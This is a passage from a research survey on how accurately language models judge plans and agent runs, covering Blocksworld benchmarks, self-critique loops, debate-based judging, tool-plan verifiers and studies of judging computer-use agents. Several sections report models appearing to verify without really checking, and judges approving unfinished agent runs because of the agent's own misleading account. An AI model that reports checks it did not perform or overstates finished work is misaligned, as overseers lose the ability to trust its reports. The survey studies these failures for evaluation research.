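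No published study appears to have measured how accurately the frontier models of 2026 judge long plans. On ACPBench Hard, Huang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.11) between a problem's plan length and its difficulty across the benchmark's eight tasks, which include validation. Because that figure combines all eight tasks, it provides little evidence of how accurately models judge plans with hundreds of actions.

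In a theoretical paper, *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer that learns to check short plans can also check longer ones. They found that this depends on the domain.

Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to check plans of any length in well-formed domains, where every effect of an action changes the state. For example, if "turn on" is possible only when a lamp is off, and "turn off" only when it is on, the two actions must alternate. The lamp's state can then be found by counting, without tracking the order of the actions. It equals the starting state (1 for on, 0 for off) plus the number of "turn on" actions minus the number of "turn off" actions. Transformers can learn to check such plans because they are good at counting over a text. The proof also covers domains whose actions never make a fact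 false, and it still holds when longer plans involve more objects than the model saw in training.

If "turn on" is also possible when the lamp is already on, counting no longer works, and the judge has to find the last action that affected the lamp. Transformers tend not to learn this in a way that extends to longer texts. If a switch toggles the lamp instead, the judge must know whether the number of presses is odd or even. Sarrof and colleagues show that some domains of both kinds fall outside the class of problems where they expect transformers to handle longer plans.

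The reported experiments on several domains agreed with these predictions. Many standard planning domains are well-formed, including Blocksworld, because picking up a block always makes the action's three preconditions false and "holding" true.

The proofs are about transformers that read a plan and answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out the state after every action, so it doesn't have to work out the lamp's state from the whole plan at once. The negative results therefore don't show that GPT-5 must fail on long plans, but they do suggest that its accuracy could vary between domains for reasons unrelated to how hard the problems look to a person.

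### Renamed actions, quantities and time

Renaming the actions and facts in Blocksworld, as Mystery Blocksworld does, made GPT-4 reject almost every valid plan. That result is now old, and the newer results on renaming mostly concern skills other than judging plans.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi renamed the facts in Blocksworld a few at a time and had a language model write plans. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them changed. The model wrote more malformed and impossible actions, but never refused to answer. A model judging plans would presumably make more mistakes too if it had the same trouble recognising which actions are possible, but Debnath and colleagues didn't ask the model to judge plans.

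PlanBench's Blocksworld problems and all of ACPBench Hard cover only classical planning. PDDL can also describe quantities, such as the fuel left in a truck, and actions that take time and overlap. To judge plans with these features, a model has to do arithmetic at each step or check that a condition holds throughout an action, not just at its start. A high score on classical plans is no evidence that it can do either.

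### Claims that no plan exists

Sometimes a model's answer is that a problem has no solution. This is a much stronger claim than a verdict on one plan, because justifying it requires ruling out every sequence of actions. In general, no short piece of evidence would let someone else check the claim.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether o1-preview could recognize unsolvable problems. They made 100 Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding a goal condition that contradicted the rest, and gave the model a full PDDL description. They also counted how many of 600 solvable problems it called impossible. In a second test, they replaced the names in the problems with random strings.

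| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problems that it recognised | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable problems for which it wrote a full plan | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable problems that it called impossible | 0% | 11.5% |

In the remaining cases, o1-preview returned an empty plan with no explanation. Earlier language models almost never labeled a problem impossible, rightly or wrongly.

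When the problems used ordinary names, o1-preview was right whenever it claimed that a problem had no solution, but it missed most of the unsolvable problems. Its claims were nearly worthless when the names were random. If one problem in ten has no solution, the measured rates imply that only about 13% of these claims would be true.

Göbel and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in a newer system. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, a simulator that listed the possible actions, executed one action at a time and showed the resulting state. The model could restart at any point. It solved 68 of the 102 competition problems, ran out of time on 28, and stopped early on the other six, declaring them unsolvable.

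At least four of those six claims were false, because the same model found valid plans for those problems when it wrote complete plans without the simulator. The other two are almost certainly false too. In Blocksworld, you can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal arrangement, so a problem is unsolvable only if its goal is contradictory. Fast Downward failed on 15 of the problems, but only because it ran out of time, so those failures don't show that no plan exists.

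The simulator gave the model correct information about every step it took, but the model hadn't tried all the other steps. Huang and colleagues provide more evidence that the two skills are separate. Qwen3.5 27B found the first impossible action in 93.1% of plans, but scored 56.9% when it had to name a fact that could never become true, or say that there was none. It scored 6.9% when it had to name an action that could never be taken, or say that there was none. Larger models and longer reasoning improved validation but hardly helped with these tasks.

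In one wrong answer, an agent had to name an action that could never happen in a delivery problem, and it chose a flight between two airports that the plane could have made immediately. The agent had guessed which places were airports from the plane's location, even though the problem description listed the airports.

Qwen's score on the question about facts rose from 55.4% to 70.0% when it received a complete list of the facts that could become true. With roughly half of the list, it scored 36.9%, lower than with no list at all, perhaps because the model treated anything missing from the list as impossible.

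## Why do models accept bad plans and reject good ones?

A model tends to accept a plan when it hardly checks it. If it does check but makes a mistake, it tends to reject the plan, because almost any mistake in tracing a valid plan makes one of its actions look impossible. These two failures seem to account for many of the wrong verdicts, although some of the evidence comes from arithmetic, puzzles and code rather than plans.

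### Is checking easier than planning?

Early optimism about self-critique rested largely on an argument from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes. Many problems take a long search to solve but only a short calculation to check. For example, one graph from the GPT-4 experiments has 14 points and 17 lines. There are about 4.8 million ways to colour the points with three colours, but checking any one of them takes at most 17 comparisons, one for each line. Planning is similar, since a planner may have to explore a huge number of states while a checker follows a single plan from start to finish. So it seems that a model should be better at judging plans than at writing them.

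Stechly and colleagues, including the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, reply that a task's complexity should make little difference to a language model. They think such models are better described as doing approximate retrieval, which means producing text that resembles their training data rather than running a procedure. If so, a short checking procedure wouldn't make checking easier for a model, because the model doesn't run it.

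GPT-4's results allow a rough test. The last column below averages its accuracy on valid and invalid solutions, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Accuracy as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 84% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 49% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 83% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 51% |

Graph colouring is hard to solve and easy to check, yet GPT-4 judged colourings no better than chance. Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld need the same search and the same check, but changing the names cut GPT-4's accuracy from 83% to 51%. Complexity can't explain either result. The Game of 24 fits the complexity argument, although a model will also have seen a lot of simple arithmetic in its training data.

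Later results give the argument more support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In every pair, the stronger model was better at judging answers (76–91% accurate) than at producing them (60–74%). But a judge that accepted every answer would have scored roughly 60–74%, because about that share of the answers were correct. The gap therefore shows that the models could spot a fair number of wrong answers, but not that checking was easy for them.

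Both views seem partly right. The complexity argument depends on a check needing few steps, which helps a model only if it carries them out. GPT-4 mostly answered straight away, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro's self-critique improved a great deal when the prompt made it look up every precondition and write out every state. Retrieval alone doesn't easily explain that improvement, unless each line of the written check is simple and familiar enough to retrieve. GPT-5's verdicts on short plans were near-perfect, but the plans came from a public benchmark with familiar names, so this result doesn't settle the question. A better test would be to have a current reasoning model judge plans with renamed actions.

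### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

GPT-4 rarely gave the right reason when it rejected a Blocksworld plan with an impossible action. Stechly and colleagues also tested it on plans that were executable but missed the goal, and for these it had to list the unmet goals. The table shows how many invalid plans it rejected, how often it identified which of these two faults the plan had, and how often its whole critique was right.

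| Invalid plans | Blocksworld: rejected | Right fault | Right critique | Mystery: rejected | Right fault | Right critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared, impossible action | 70 of 100 | 63 | 8 | 100 of 100 | 100 | 24 |
| Prepared, goal missed | 98 of 100 | 12 | 12 | 98 of 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Random actions | 100 of 100 | 94 | 2 | 100 of 100 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-4's own, impossible action | 25 of 40 | 24 | 0 | 89 of 89 | 89 | 12 |
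| GPT-4's own, goal missed | 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only 24 of the 296 rejections in Blocksworld (8%) and 107 of the 395 in Mystery Blocksworld (27%) came with a correct critique. Some of the other critiques may have been partly right, since one that named the right action but the wrong precondition presumably counted as incorrect.

Two entries look doubtful. The original table gives the 59 as both "59/100" and "100%". The row for prepared plans that miss the goal is identical in the two domains, which may be a copying error. If GPT-4 actually rejected 83 of those Blocksworld plans rather than 98, the appendix would match the headline count of 64 wrongly accepted plans; as printed, it falls 15 short.

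In the Mystery tests, GPT-4 often rejected bad plans without identifying what was wrong with them. It rejected 98 of the 100 prepared plans that missed the goal, but recognised that fault in only 12. The answer format offered only two kinds of fault, so in the other 86 cases it presumably called some action impossible when every action was possible.

GPT-4's critiques were more often right in Mystery Blocksworld, even though its verdicts there were almost worthless. This may be because it tends to reject plans and blame the first action. In the one complete Mystery loop in the appendix, GPT-4 rejected 15 invalid plans in a row and blamed the first action 13 times. Tracing those 13 plans by hand shows that the first action was impossible in 11 of them. A model that rejects every plan this way will often be right about random plans, which tend to fail early, but wrong about every valid plan.

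Asking GPT-4 for its reason before its verdict hardly changed its total number of mistakes in Blocksworld. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4 might have been choosing a verdict and then making up a reason. When Stechly and colleagues reversed the order, false rejections fell from 24 to 13, but false acceptances rose from 64 to 76.

In the Game of 24, a model can reach the right verdict from wrong arithmetic. GPT-4 had to calculate the value of an expression and then say whether it equaled 24. On random expressions, it got the value right 48.8% of the time but the verdict right 95.5% of the time, because a miscalculated value is usually still not 24. On correct expressions, a miscalculation nearly always led to a false rejection, and GPT-4 got the value right 81.6% of the time and the verdict right 79.1% of the time. In a few cases, it calculated 24 and still marked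 the expression wrong. When the prompt asked only for the value and didn't mention 24, its accuracy at calculating random expressions rose to 60.3%.

Plans should show the same imbalance. Suppose a judge checks ten-action plans and has a 2% chance of misjudging each action. It would reject about 18% of valid plans, because one slip on any action is enough. It would accept an invalid plan with a single impossible action less than 2% of the time, because the slip would have to fall on that action. A judge that checks each action should therefore make more false rejections than false acceptances, and a high rate of false acceptances suggests a cause other than occasional slips.

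### Losing track of the state

A judge that tracks the state incorrectly can reject a good step or pass a bad one. In one Blocksworld example, the orange block starts on yellow, yellow is on red, and blue is on the table. The plan moves orange to the table, puts yellow on orange, stacks blue on red, and then lifts yellow again. GPT-4 rejected this second lift because yellow supposedly had "the blue block on top of it", although its previous sentence had correctly placed blue on red. The plan does fail, but two steps later, when it tries to pick up red from underneath blue.

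Gemini did better when it wrote out preconditions and states, which also suggests that tracking the changing state is part of the difficulty. But it can't be the only difficulty, because GPT-4 judged graph colourings at chance level, and a colouring has no changing state to track.

### Invented and missed conditions

GPT-4's first colouring of the 14-point graph contained three conflicts. Its critique named one of them, missed the other two, and objected to a line between points 0 and 3 that doesn't exist. According to Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same colour and claimed that a line joined them. It invented lines for 72 of 100 correct colourings, but for only 26 of 100 random ones. Random colourings contain many real conflicts, so a guess often names a real one. In rare cases, GPT-4 reversed the rule and objected that two points of the same colour were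 *not* connected.

GPT-4 made similar mistakes about preconditions. In the Mystery loop, the action "feast object b from object c" needed the fact "province object b", which the problem listed. GPT-4 rejected the action, claiming that the fact was missing. When the same step came up three rounds later, GPT-4 listed the fact as true and then denied it in the next sentence.

GPT-4 was inconsistent even about a single action. Five of the plans in that loop began with "attack object b", which was impossible each time for the same reason, but GPT-4 rejected the action three times and accepted it twice. A judge that is unreliable in this way can accept a bad plan by missing a real fault or reject a good one by reporting a fault that isn't there.

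Familiar names probably prevent some of these mistakes, since GPT-4 accepted 78 of 100 prepared valid plans with the ordinary names but only 3 with the new ones. The new names may also mislead the model. "Feast" stands for lifting one block off another, but GPT-4 wrote about the object that performs the feast, as if the object were eating.

### Skipped checks and borrowed ideas

Wrong acceptances are harder to diagnose. In these loops, the prompt told GPT-4 to write only "Plan is valid" if it approved a plan, so it did not have to show its reasoning.

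One loop gives a clue. The goal was to have red on orange, blue on red, and yellow on blue. GPT-4 correctly objected that its plan stacked orange on red when red wasn't clear. The revised plan stacked orange on blue instead, which was legal but led away from the goal. GPT-4 accepted this plan even though it met only one of the three goal conditions, probably because it had checked only for impossible actions.

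Reasoning models write much more before they answer, but the extra text doesn't guarantee that they really check their work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites analyses of "fake" verification, in which a model appears to review its work but the review has little effect on the answer.

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at how judges go wrong. They used newer models, but tested them on code and grid puzzles, not plans. A proposer answers a problem, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. In some runs, the proposer also argues for its answer. In others, another copy of the proposer's model acts as a critic and tells the judge whether it agrees with the answer.

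The paper attributes most errors on code to shortcutting, which presumably means giving a verdict without working through the program. On the puzzles, most errors came from inheriting the proposer's frame, such as when a judge adopts the proposer's idea of the hidden rule instead of testing it. Judges who heard only the proposer's arguments became more willing to agree, whether or not the answer was right.

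A critic lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in the three pairs of models where it helped, while the false negative rate stayed about the same. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program might fail. This fits the idea that judges wrongly accept answers because they check too little.

Wrong rejections could come from mistakes in checking. The judge's prompt for code told it to trace an example through the program and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. Elasky and colleagues examined cases in which a judge accepted a program after the critic's opening view but rejected it after a full debate, even though the proposer and critic both considered it correct. The judge had often invented an input that supposedly broke the program and made arithmetic mistakes while tracing it.

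Removing those instructions, along with two others about the standard of proof, made the smaller judge more accurate. When it saw only the answer, its score rose from 0.66 to 0.75 on macro-F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. A larger judge's score hardly changed.

With Gemini, stricter instructions improved the self-critique loop instead. The difference probably comes from the kind of check. To check a PDDL plan, a model looks up preconditions that are already listed. To check a program, it has to come up with a test that would expose a bug and then trace the program without running it, which gives a weak model many more chances to make a mistake.

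### Would a different model judge better?

A model that judges its own work may repeat the mistake that produced it. The Game of 24 offers fairly direct evidence of this:

| Expressions | Value right | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct expression with one operation changed | 47.5% | 92.1% |
| Correct expression with one number changed | 52.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4's own | 55% | 71% |

GPT-4's arithmetic was no worse on expressions it had proposed itself, but its verdicts on them were worse. Its arithmetic errors on those expressions must therefore have produced 24 more often. It may have repeated the error that led it to propose the expression, or its own wrong expressions may have had values closer to 24, so that a smaller error was enough.

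The evidence from plans is weaker. GPT-4 accepted its own Blocksworld plans more often than prepared ones, but for plans with an impossible action the difference could easily be chance. The difference for valid plans is too large to dismiss as chance, but GPT-4's own valid plans were for problems it could solve, and plans for those problems were probably easier to check. Elasky and colleagues mention earlier research that found a "self-enhancement bias" in language models used as judges, but that research was about preferences between chat answers.

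Using a different model as the judge doesn't help if it is much weaker than the proposer. When Qwen3.5-122B wrote the programs, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.66 when judging only the answers. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.80 on the same answers, even though they were its own. With the simpler prompt, the scores were closer, at 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger one.

A second look by the same model can also help. When Qwen3.5-122B served as proposer, critic and judge, showing the judge the critic's opening view raised the judge's score from 0.80 to 0.85. Copies of one model share many weaknesses, but evidently they don't always make the same mistakes. Further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

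The critic didn't always help. In two of the five pairs, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less for itself once it had the critic's opinion. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B had made an independent check 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. Its overall score barely changed, presumably because it had replaced its own judgement with one of about the same quality. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that adding a reviewer doesn't always add an independent check.

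In each of the five pairs, both models come from the same family, such as two versions of Claude Opus or two sizes of Qwen. The experiments therefore can't show how much an equally capable judge from another developer would gain from having different blind spots.

### What does training a model to verify change?

If models judge badly because they don't check, training could teach them to check. *Learning to Self-Verify* compares two ways of training small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One rewards the model for solving a problem, and the other rewards it only for judging correctly whether its own solution is right. The second method uses equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

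The trained models then judged solutions written by a different model. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Parameters | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to solve problems had no consistent effect on judgement, much as Yu and colleagues found with their far smaller models. Training to verify helped models of all three sizes, but at 7 billion parameters it beat training to solve by less than one point. Larger models might gain nothing more from training to verify than from training to solve. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether false acceptances or false rejections fell.

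The models trained to verify also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. The 7-billion-parameter verifier averaged 38.4% on six test sets, compared with 38.9% for the solver, and used about a quarter as many tokens. It recovered more often when GPT-4.1 had planted mistakes in the first part of a solution.

Better judgement also made self-checking more useful. The smallest model answered each problem several times, and the researchers combined a majority vote over its answers with the model's own verdicts. Adding the verdicts raised the score of the version trained to verify on three of four test sets, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. It lowered the score of the version trained to solve on two sets and raised it by 0.2 points on another. These effects are small, and the 3.4-point gain amounts to one extra problem on a 30-problem exam.

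The verification training left out problems on which all of the model's answers were wrong, because they seemed to offer little to learn from. But a self-critique loop most needs strict verification on those problems, and a model trained this way gets no practice at rejecting one attempt after another.

The study does not establish whether its results extend to planning. The closest evidence still comes from the Granite 8B model that Kokel and colleagues trained on questions about plans. Its skill at validation carried over only partly to new domains.

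## Do the findings carry over to everyday plans and agent tasks?

A Blocksworld plan comes with a complete domain model, so a program can decide whether a verdict on it is right. People mostly ask language models for other kinds of plans, such as a weekend trip, a schedule of meetings, a list of chores for a household robot, or a series of calls to software tools. They state these plans in ordinary language without writing down every precondition, and no equivalent of VAL exists to check them. Researchers who test judges on such plans must compare the verdicts with something else, and their choice limits what the results can show.

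### A trip in which every step looks fine

Suppose someone in London wants three nights in Lisbon on a budget of €600. The hotel must cost no more than €100 a night, and the traveller has a meeting until 15:00 on Friday. An assistant proposes this:

| Step | Checked on its own | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly out on Friday at 18:30, back on Monday evening | Leaves after the meeting | €180 | €180 |
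| Take the airport bus both ways | Runs at those times | €20 | €200 |
| Stay three nights at €95 | Under €100 a night | €285 | €485 |
| Eat out on four days at €35 a day | A modest amount | €140 | €625 |

The plan is €25 over budget, although no single step is wrong. A judge that only checks whether each step is possible will accept it. To find the fault, the judge has to add up the costs and compare the total with the budget in the request. The right critique is that the total is too high, not that the hotel is too expensive, because any of several changes could fix it. After each change, the judge has to check the whole plan again. For example, a flight that costs €40 less but leaves at 14:00 would meet the budget but clash with the meeting.

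A program can easily add up the costs, but deciding which costs to include is harder. If the traveller meant the budget to cover only transport and the hotel, the total is €485 and the plan is fine. Two careful people could disagree about what the traveller meant, and then there is no correct verdict to measure a judge against.

Broken constraints are common in plans of this kind. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on writing plans for tasks that need software tools. For 11 of them, the most common fault in complete plans was breaking an explicit constraint. GPT-5 did so in 16.4% of complete plans, but in only 5.9% of cases where it had to choose the next one to three actions. For GPT-4o, the figures were 43.7% and 7.4%. The comparison is loose, because the two settings used different tasks and the category covers any explicit instruction, not just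 totals. But it suggests that models overlook conditions on the whole plan more easily than conditions on the next step.

### Revising a plan with and without an outside check

*GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting a plan before it runs. The plans were chains of tool calls, such as downloading a file, converting it and editing the result. Each tool accepts and produces certain types of data, so a plan forms a graph in which arrows show which call feeds which. In one example, a plan sends a poster to the tool meant for a chart, and the chart to the tool meant for the poster. Each step reads well on its own, and the types still match because both files are images.

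GPT-4o revised every plan once, with one of four kinds of help:

- **None.** The model rereads its plan and rewrites it.
- **A model as reviewer.** A language model compares the steps with the request and suggests changes.
- **A type check.** A program looks for connections between tools whose types don't match, and GPT-4o repairs them.
- **A graph verifier.** A small neural network scores the whole plan and estimates the risk at each step and connection. If the overall score is low, GPT-4o may edit the risky places, choosing from a list of suitable tools. The edited plan replaces the original only if its score is higher.

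To train the network, the researchers damaged correct plans by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting steps from the middle, or merging several steps into one. The network learned to score intact plans near 1 and damaged ones lower, and to locate the damage.

The table shows the percentage of plans that were correct after revision. Each figure is an average over three planning methods, with 500 requests per dataset.

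| Dataset | Original plan | No help | Model as reviewer | Type check | Graph verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 35.7 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 43.7 |
| Multimedia | 51.8 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Daily life | 65.6 | 43.1 | 36.5 | 65.6 | 78.0 |
| UltraTool | 35.7 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 38.2 | 43.6 |

Revision without help lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of dataset and planning method. The model reviewer lowered it in nine. The type check never lowered accuracy, but it made no difference in six cases, probably because the plans had no mismatched types. The graph verifier raised accuracy in all 12, though in one case by only 0.2 points.

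A plan counts as right here only if it has exactly the same tools and connections as a single reference plan, so a different plan that would work just as well counts as wrong. This probably exaggerates the damage from revision in the daily-life dataset, which covers tasks like web searches and shopping. When GPT-4o revised plans it had written in one go, its score for choosing the right tools hardly changed (97.1% to 96.9%), but its score for connecting them fell from 84.2% to 60.1%. Some of the changed connections may have been harmless, since the order of two errands often doesn't matter.

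The reference plans also favour the graph verifier. It was trained on about 2,700 of them from each dataset, and its inputs include how often one tool follows another in those plans. It could have learned the reference writers' habits as well as what makes a plan work. The unaided model had no such training. Running the plans would give a fairer comparison.

The experiment also doesn't isolate judgement, because the unaided model's rewrite always replaced the original plan, even when it was no better, while the graph verifier could keep the original. The scores are for the final plans, so they don't give either judge's false positive or false negative rate. They do show that it was a bad idea to ask GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to improve a tool plan without telling it what was wrong.

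But a weak outside check can make plans worse. Hao and colleagues also trained a simpler network that scored steps and connections largely in isolation. Applied to plans from their strongest planning method, this network lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 33.0% on the AI-model dataset and from 57.0% to 50.0% on multimedia. The full graph verifier couldn't have caught the Lisbon error either, because its graph records types of input and output, not prices.

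### Whole plans gain, next steps suffer

Sun, Wang and colleagues obtained a more favourable result for self-critique, at least on complete plans. Six open-weight models wrote answers, received a critique, and revised them once. The critique came either from the same model or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger one. In half of the runs, the critique prompt listed six types of error to look for, such as a broken constraint, a missing prerequisite or an invented tool. These are the average percentages of correct answers over the six models:

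| Critique | Complete plans | Next one to three actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 71.2 |
| Own, general | 26.3 | 63.3 |
| Own, with list of errors | 44.6 | 66.2 |
| Claude's, general | 37.7 | 74.9 |
| Claude's, with list of errors | 53.7 | 75.9 |

Self-critique nearly doubled the share of correct plans when the prompt included the list. Without the list, it added about three points, and one model got worse. When models were asked for the next few actions, self-critique mostly lowered accuracy with either prompt. Sun, Wang and colleagues attribute this to models over-correcting and inventing alternatives. There was also less room to improve, because about 71% of these short answers were already right.

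Claude's critiques never lowered a model's score on either task. Claude was a much better planner than the six models it advised, so this shows the value of a stronger adviser more than that of a second opinion.

A language model also decided which answers were correct. It saw a reference solution but was allowed to accept other plans that would work. This avoids the main weakness of exact matching, but the grader's own mistakes can affect the results. The largest gains are also hard to interpret because the grader marked plans by the same six types of error that the better critique prompt listed. The list may have led the models to check their plans properly, much as the strict checking prompt did for Gemini in Blocksworld, but it may also have helped them tailor their answers to the grading criteria.

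Running the plans helps to separate these explanations. In another test, three models wrote plans for 200 tasks in each of two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. Gemini 3 Pro criticised the plans, using the same six types of error, and the models revised them. The same agent then carried out the original and revised versions. These are averages over the three models:

| Environment | Plans the grader called correct | Result when carried out |
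|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 72.8% → 88.2% | 81.4% → 85.8% similarity to the expected run |
| τ²-bench | 36.8% → 70.5% | 0.59 → 0.64 average reward |

Every model did better with the revised plans in both environments, so the critiques had some practical value. But on τ²-bench, the share of approved plans almost doubled while the reward rose by about a tenth. Some gap is expected, because the measures have different units and an agent can depart from a bad plan once it sees what the tools return. Even so, a large rise in a grader's score is poor evidence of an equally large rise in what the plan achieves.

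Gemini 3 Pro also seems to have seen reference material that the planning models didn't have, since its prompt included an instruction not to leak any. The test therefore shows what a critic can do with such material, which an assistant checking a plan for a user's new request wouldn't have.

### What the text leaves out

A judge can compare a prose plan with the conditions in the request, but a missing precondition may not appear anywhere in the text. Sun, Wang and colleagues give the example of a task to make tea when there is no cup. They tested this kind of gap with 400 impossible tasks of four types and counted how often each model refused to plan. The table shows three of the types, in percent:

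| Model | Conditions contradict each other | Needed information is missing | Needed tool is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 |

All three models were better at detecting stated contradictions than missing information. In one task, the user asks the agent to add "the bio prefix that I mentioned in our phone call", but the agent has no record of the call. Claude went ahead with about four in five of the tasks with missing information.

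These models were only asked to write plans, and a separate prompt to look for gaps might have helped. But the result suggests that a model reviewing a household or travel plan may approve it because nothing in the text looks wrong. A formal planner with a complete domain model would find no plan for making tea if no cup were available.

### Judging a finished run

The largest test of judges on everyday tasks, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), covered runs that had already taken place. It used 1,019 recordings of agents working on computers and phones. The tasks ranged from routine chores to professional work in several applications, and some took up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each run as a success or failure, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. Twenty-seven models then judged the runs from the last five screenshots and the agent's written record of its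 reasoning and actions.

Human labels are the best substitute for ground truth in any of these studies, though the labeling was strict. A run counted as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it on the computer. The judges' prompt contained the same rule.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%. It accepted 11.1% of the failed runs and rejected 8.9% of the successful ones. On 284 harder runs, many of which human labellers had disagreed about, it was 69.7% accurate. About 70% of those runs were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have done about as well. The average judge scored 52%.

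Most of the 27 judges were too lenient. Overall, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and the most common mistake by far was accepting a task the agent hadn't finished. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the written record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, whereas changing which screenshots the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. In one case, the agent never ran a command the task required, but its written account misled judges into accepting the run.

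This study also compared judges from different developers, which the debate experiments did not. Those judges agreed with each other almost as often as judges from the same family did, and they tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the three best judges scored only about one point higher than the best judge alone.

Training can reduce the leniency. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 97,000 judgements that several strong judges had agreed on, then trained it further on runs that looked successful but weren't. Its rate of wrong acceptances fell from 40.1% to 14.0% and its accuracy improved by nine points, but the share of good runs it rejected rose from 1.1% to 13.4%.

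### Why are long runs harder to judge?

Sun, Cheng and colleagues also tested eight judges on runs from OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks in which a hand-written script checks each result. False positives, where a judge accepted a failed run, made up 88% of the judges' errors. On runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57, and what the paper calls the false positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37. Both of those rates must be shares of all runs, because false positives made up about that much of the total. They would be higher as shares of failed runs, the definition used for the rates elsewhere.

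The paper's explanation is that the last five screenshots can't confirm that a long task was completed. If an agent had to rename a file at step 4 and send an email at step 30, the final screenshots might show only the email. The judge would then have to rely on the agent's claim that it renamed the file.

This is plausible, but two other results make it less certain. On the 1,019 runs with human labels, giving judges from one to 16 screenshots made no consistent difference. Failed runs in that collection were also much longer than successful ones. If the same is true of OSWorld, a lenient judge would make more mistakes on long runs simply because more of them had failed. For example, a judge that accepts 60% of failed runs, whatever their length, would produce the reported rise if 33% of the short runs and 62% of the long ones had failed.

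OSWorld's scripts are imperfect, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be correct judgments. Sun, Cheng and colleagues think the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than their agreement with the scripts.

None of these rates applies directly to plans. Someone judging whether a finished run reached its goal can see at least part of the evidence on the screen, but someone judging a plan has to predict whether it would reach the goal from the text alone. Judges' reliance on the agent's own account is the more worrying finding for plan review, because a plan consists entirely of the planner's account of what will happen.

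### Judging with the answer in hand

A language model did far better at grading answers in a benchmark on reasoning and planning for robots. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 699 questions about images of scenes that a robot might face, such as kitchens and rooms to cross. It is unrelated to PlanBench, the collection on which GPT-5 judged formal plans. Of these questions, 230 ask for a plan, for instance to rearrange objects, find a route or carry out steps that depend on each other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the answers, and it agreed with people on all 200 verdicts that the researchers checked at random.

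The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received the correct answer to each question. For questions with several valid answers, it also received hints written by people, such as which steps could be swapped or which other names for an object were acceptable. Suppose the reference plan for making tea is to boil the water, put a teabag in the cup and pour. A hint might allow the teabag to go in before the water boils. The judge then only has to recognise this variation, because a person has already worked out that it is harmless.

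Even for this easier job, the true disagreement rate could still be about 1.5%, despite there being no disagreements in 200 verdicts. Only about 66 of the 200 would have been planning questions, and the rate for those alone could be over 4%. Around a quarter of all the questions were multiple choice, which are too easy to grade with an answer key to test the grader much.

In the Lisbon example, a reference answer and hints would state that meals count towards the budget and that the total must not exceed €600. The model would then have little left to judge, and would probably get it right. But somebody has to write such an answer key for each request, which is practical for a benchmark but rarely for a traveller. A benchmark with an answer key can measure how well models plan, but its grader's perfect record is no evidence that the same model could check a new plan without a key.

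## What does a model's objection tell us about a planner's plan?

A language model's objection to a formal planner's plan may come from a mistake in the model's checking, or it may be the only sign that the planner used a wrong description of the world. How much weight the objection deserves depends mainly on what it is about.

| Disagreement | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The language model calls a plan invalid, but a sound verifier accepts it | The verifier's verdict |
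| The language model accepts a plan, but the verifier rejects it | The verifier's verdict, which anyone can check by hand |
| The planner finds no plan in time, and the language model offers one | The verifier, once it has checked the offered plan |
| The language model says that the domain model or the goal is wrong | Only evidence from outside the domain model |

### Disagreements about validity

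If VAL accepts a plan and a language model calls it invalid, the model must be wrong about validity, barring a bug in VAL like the ones Abdulaziz and Lammich found. A more accurate model will raise fewer of these objections, but those it raises will still be wrong.

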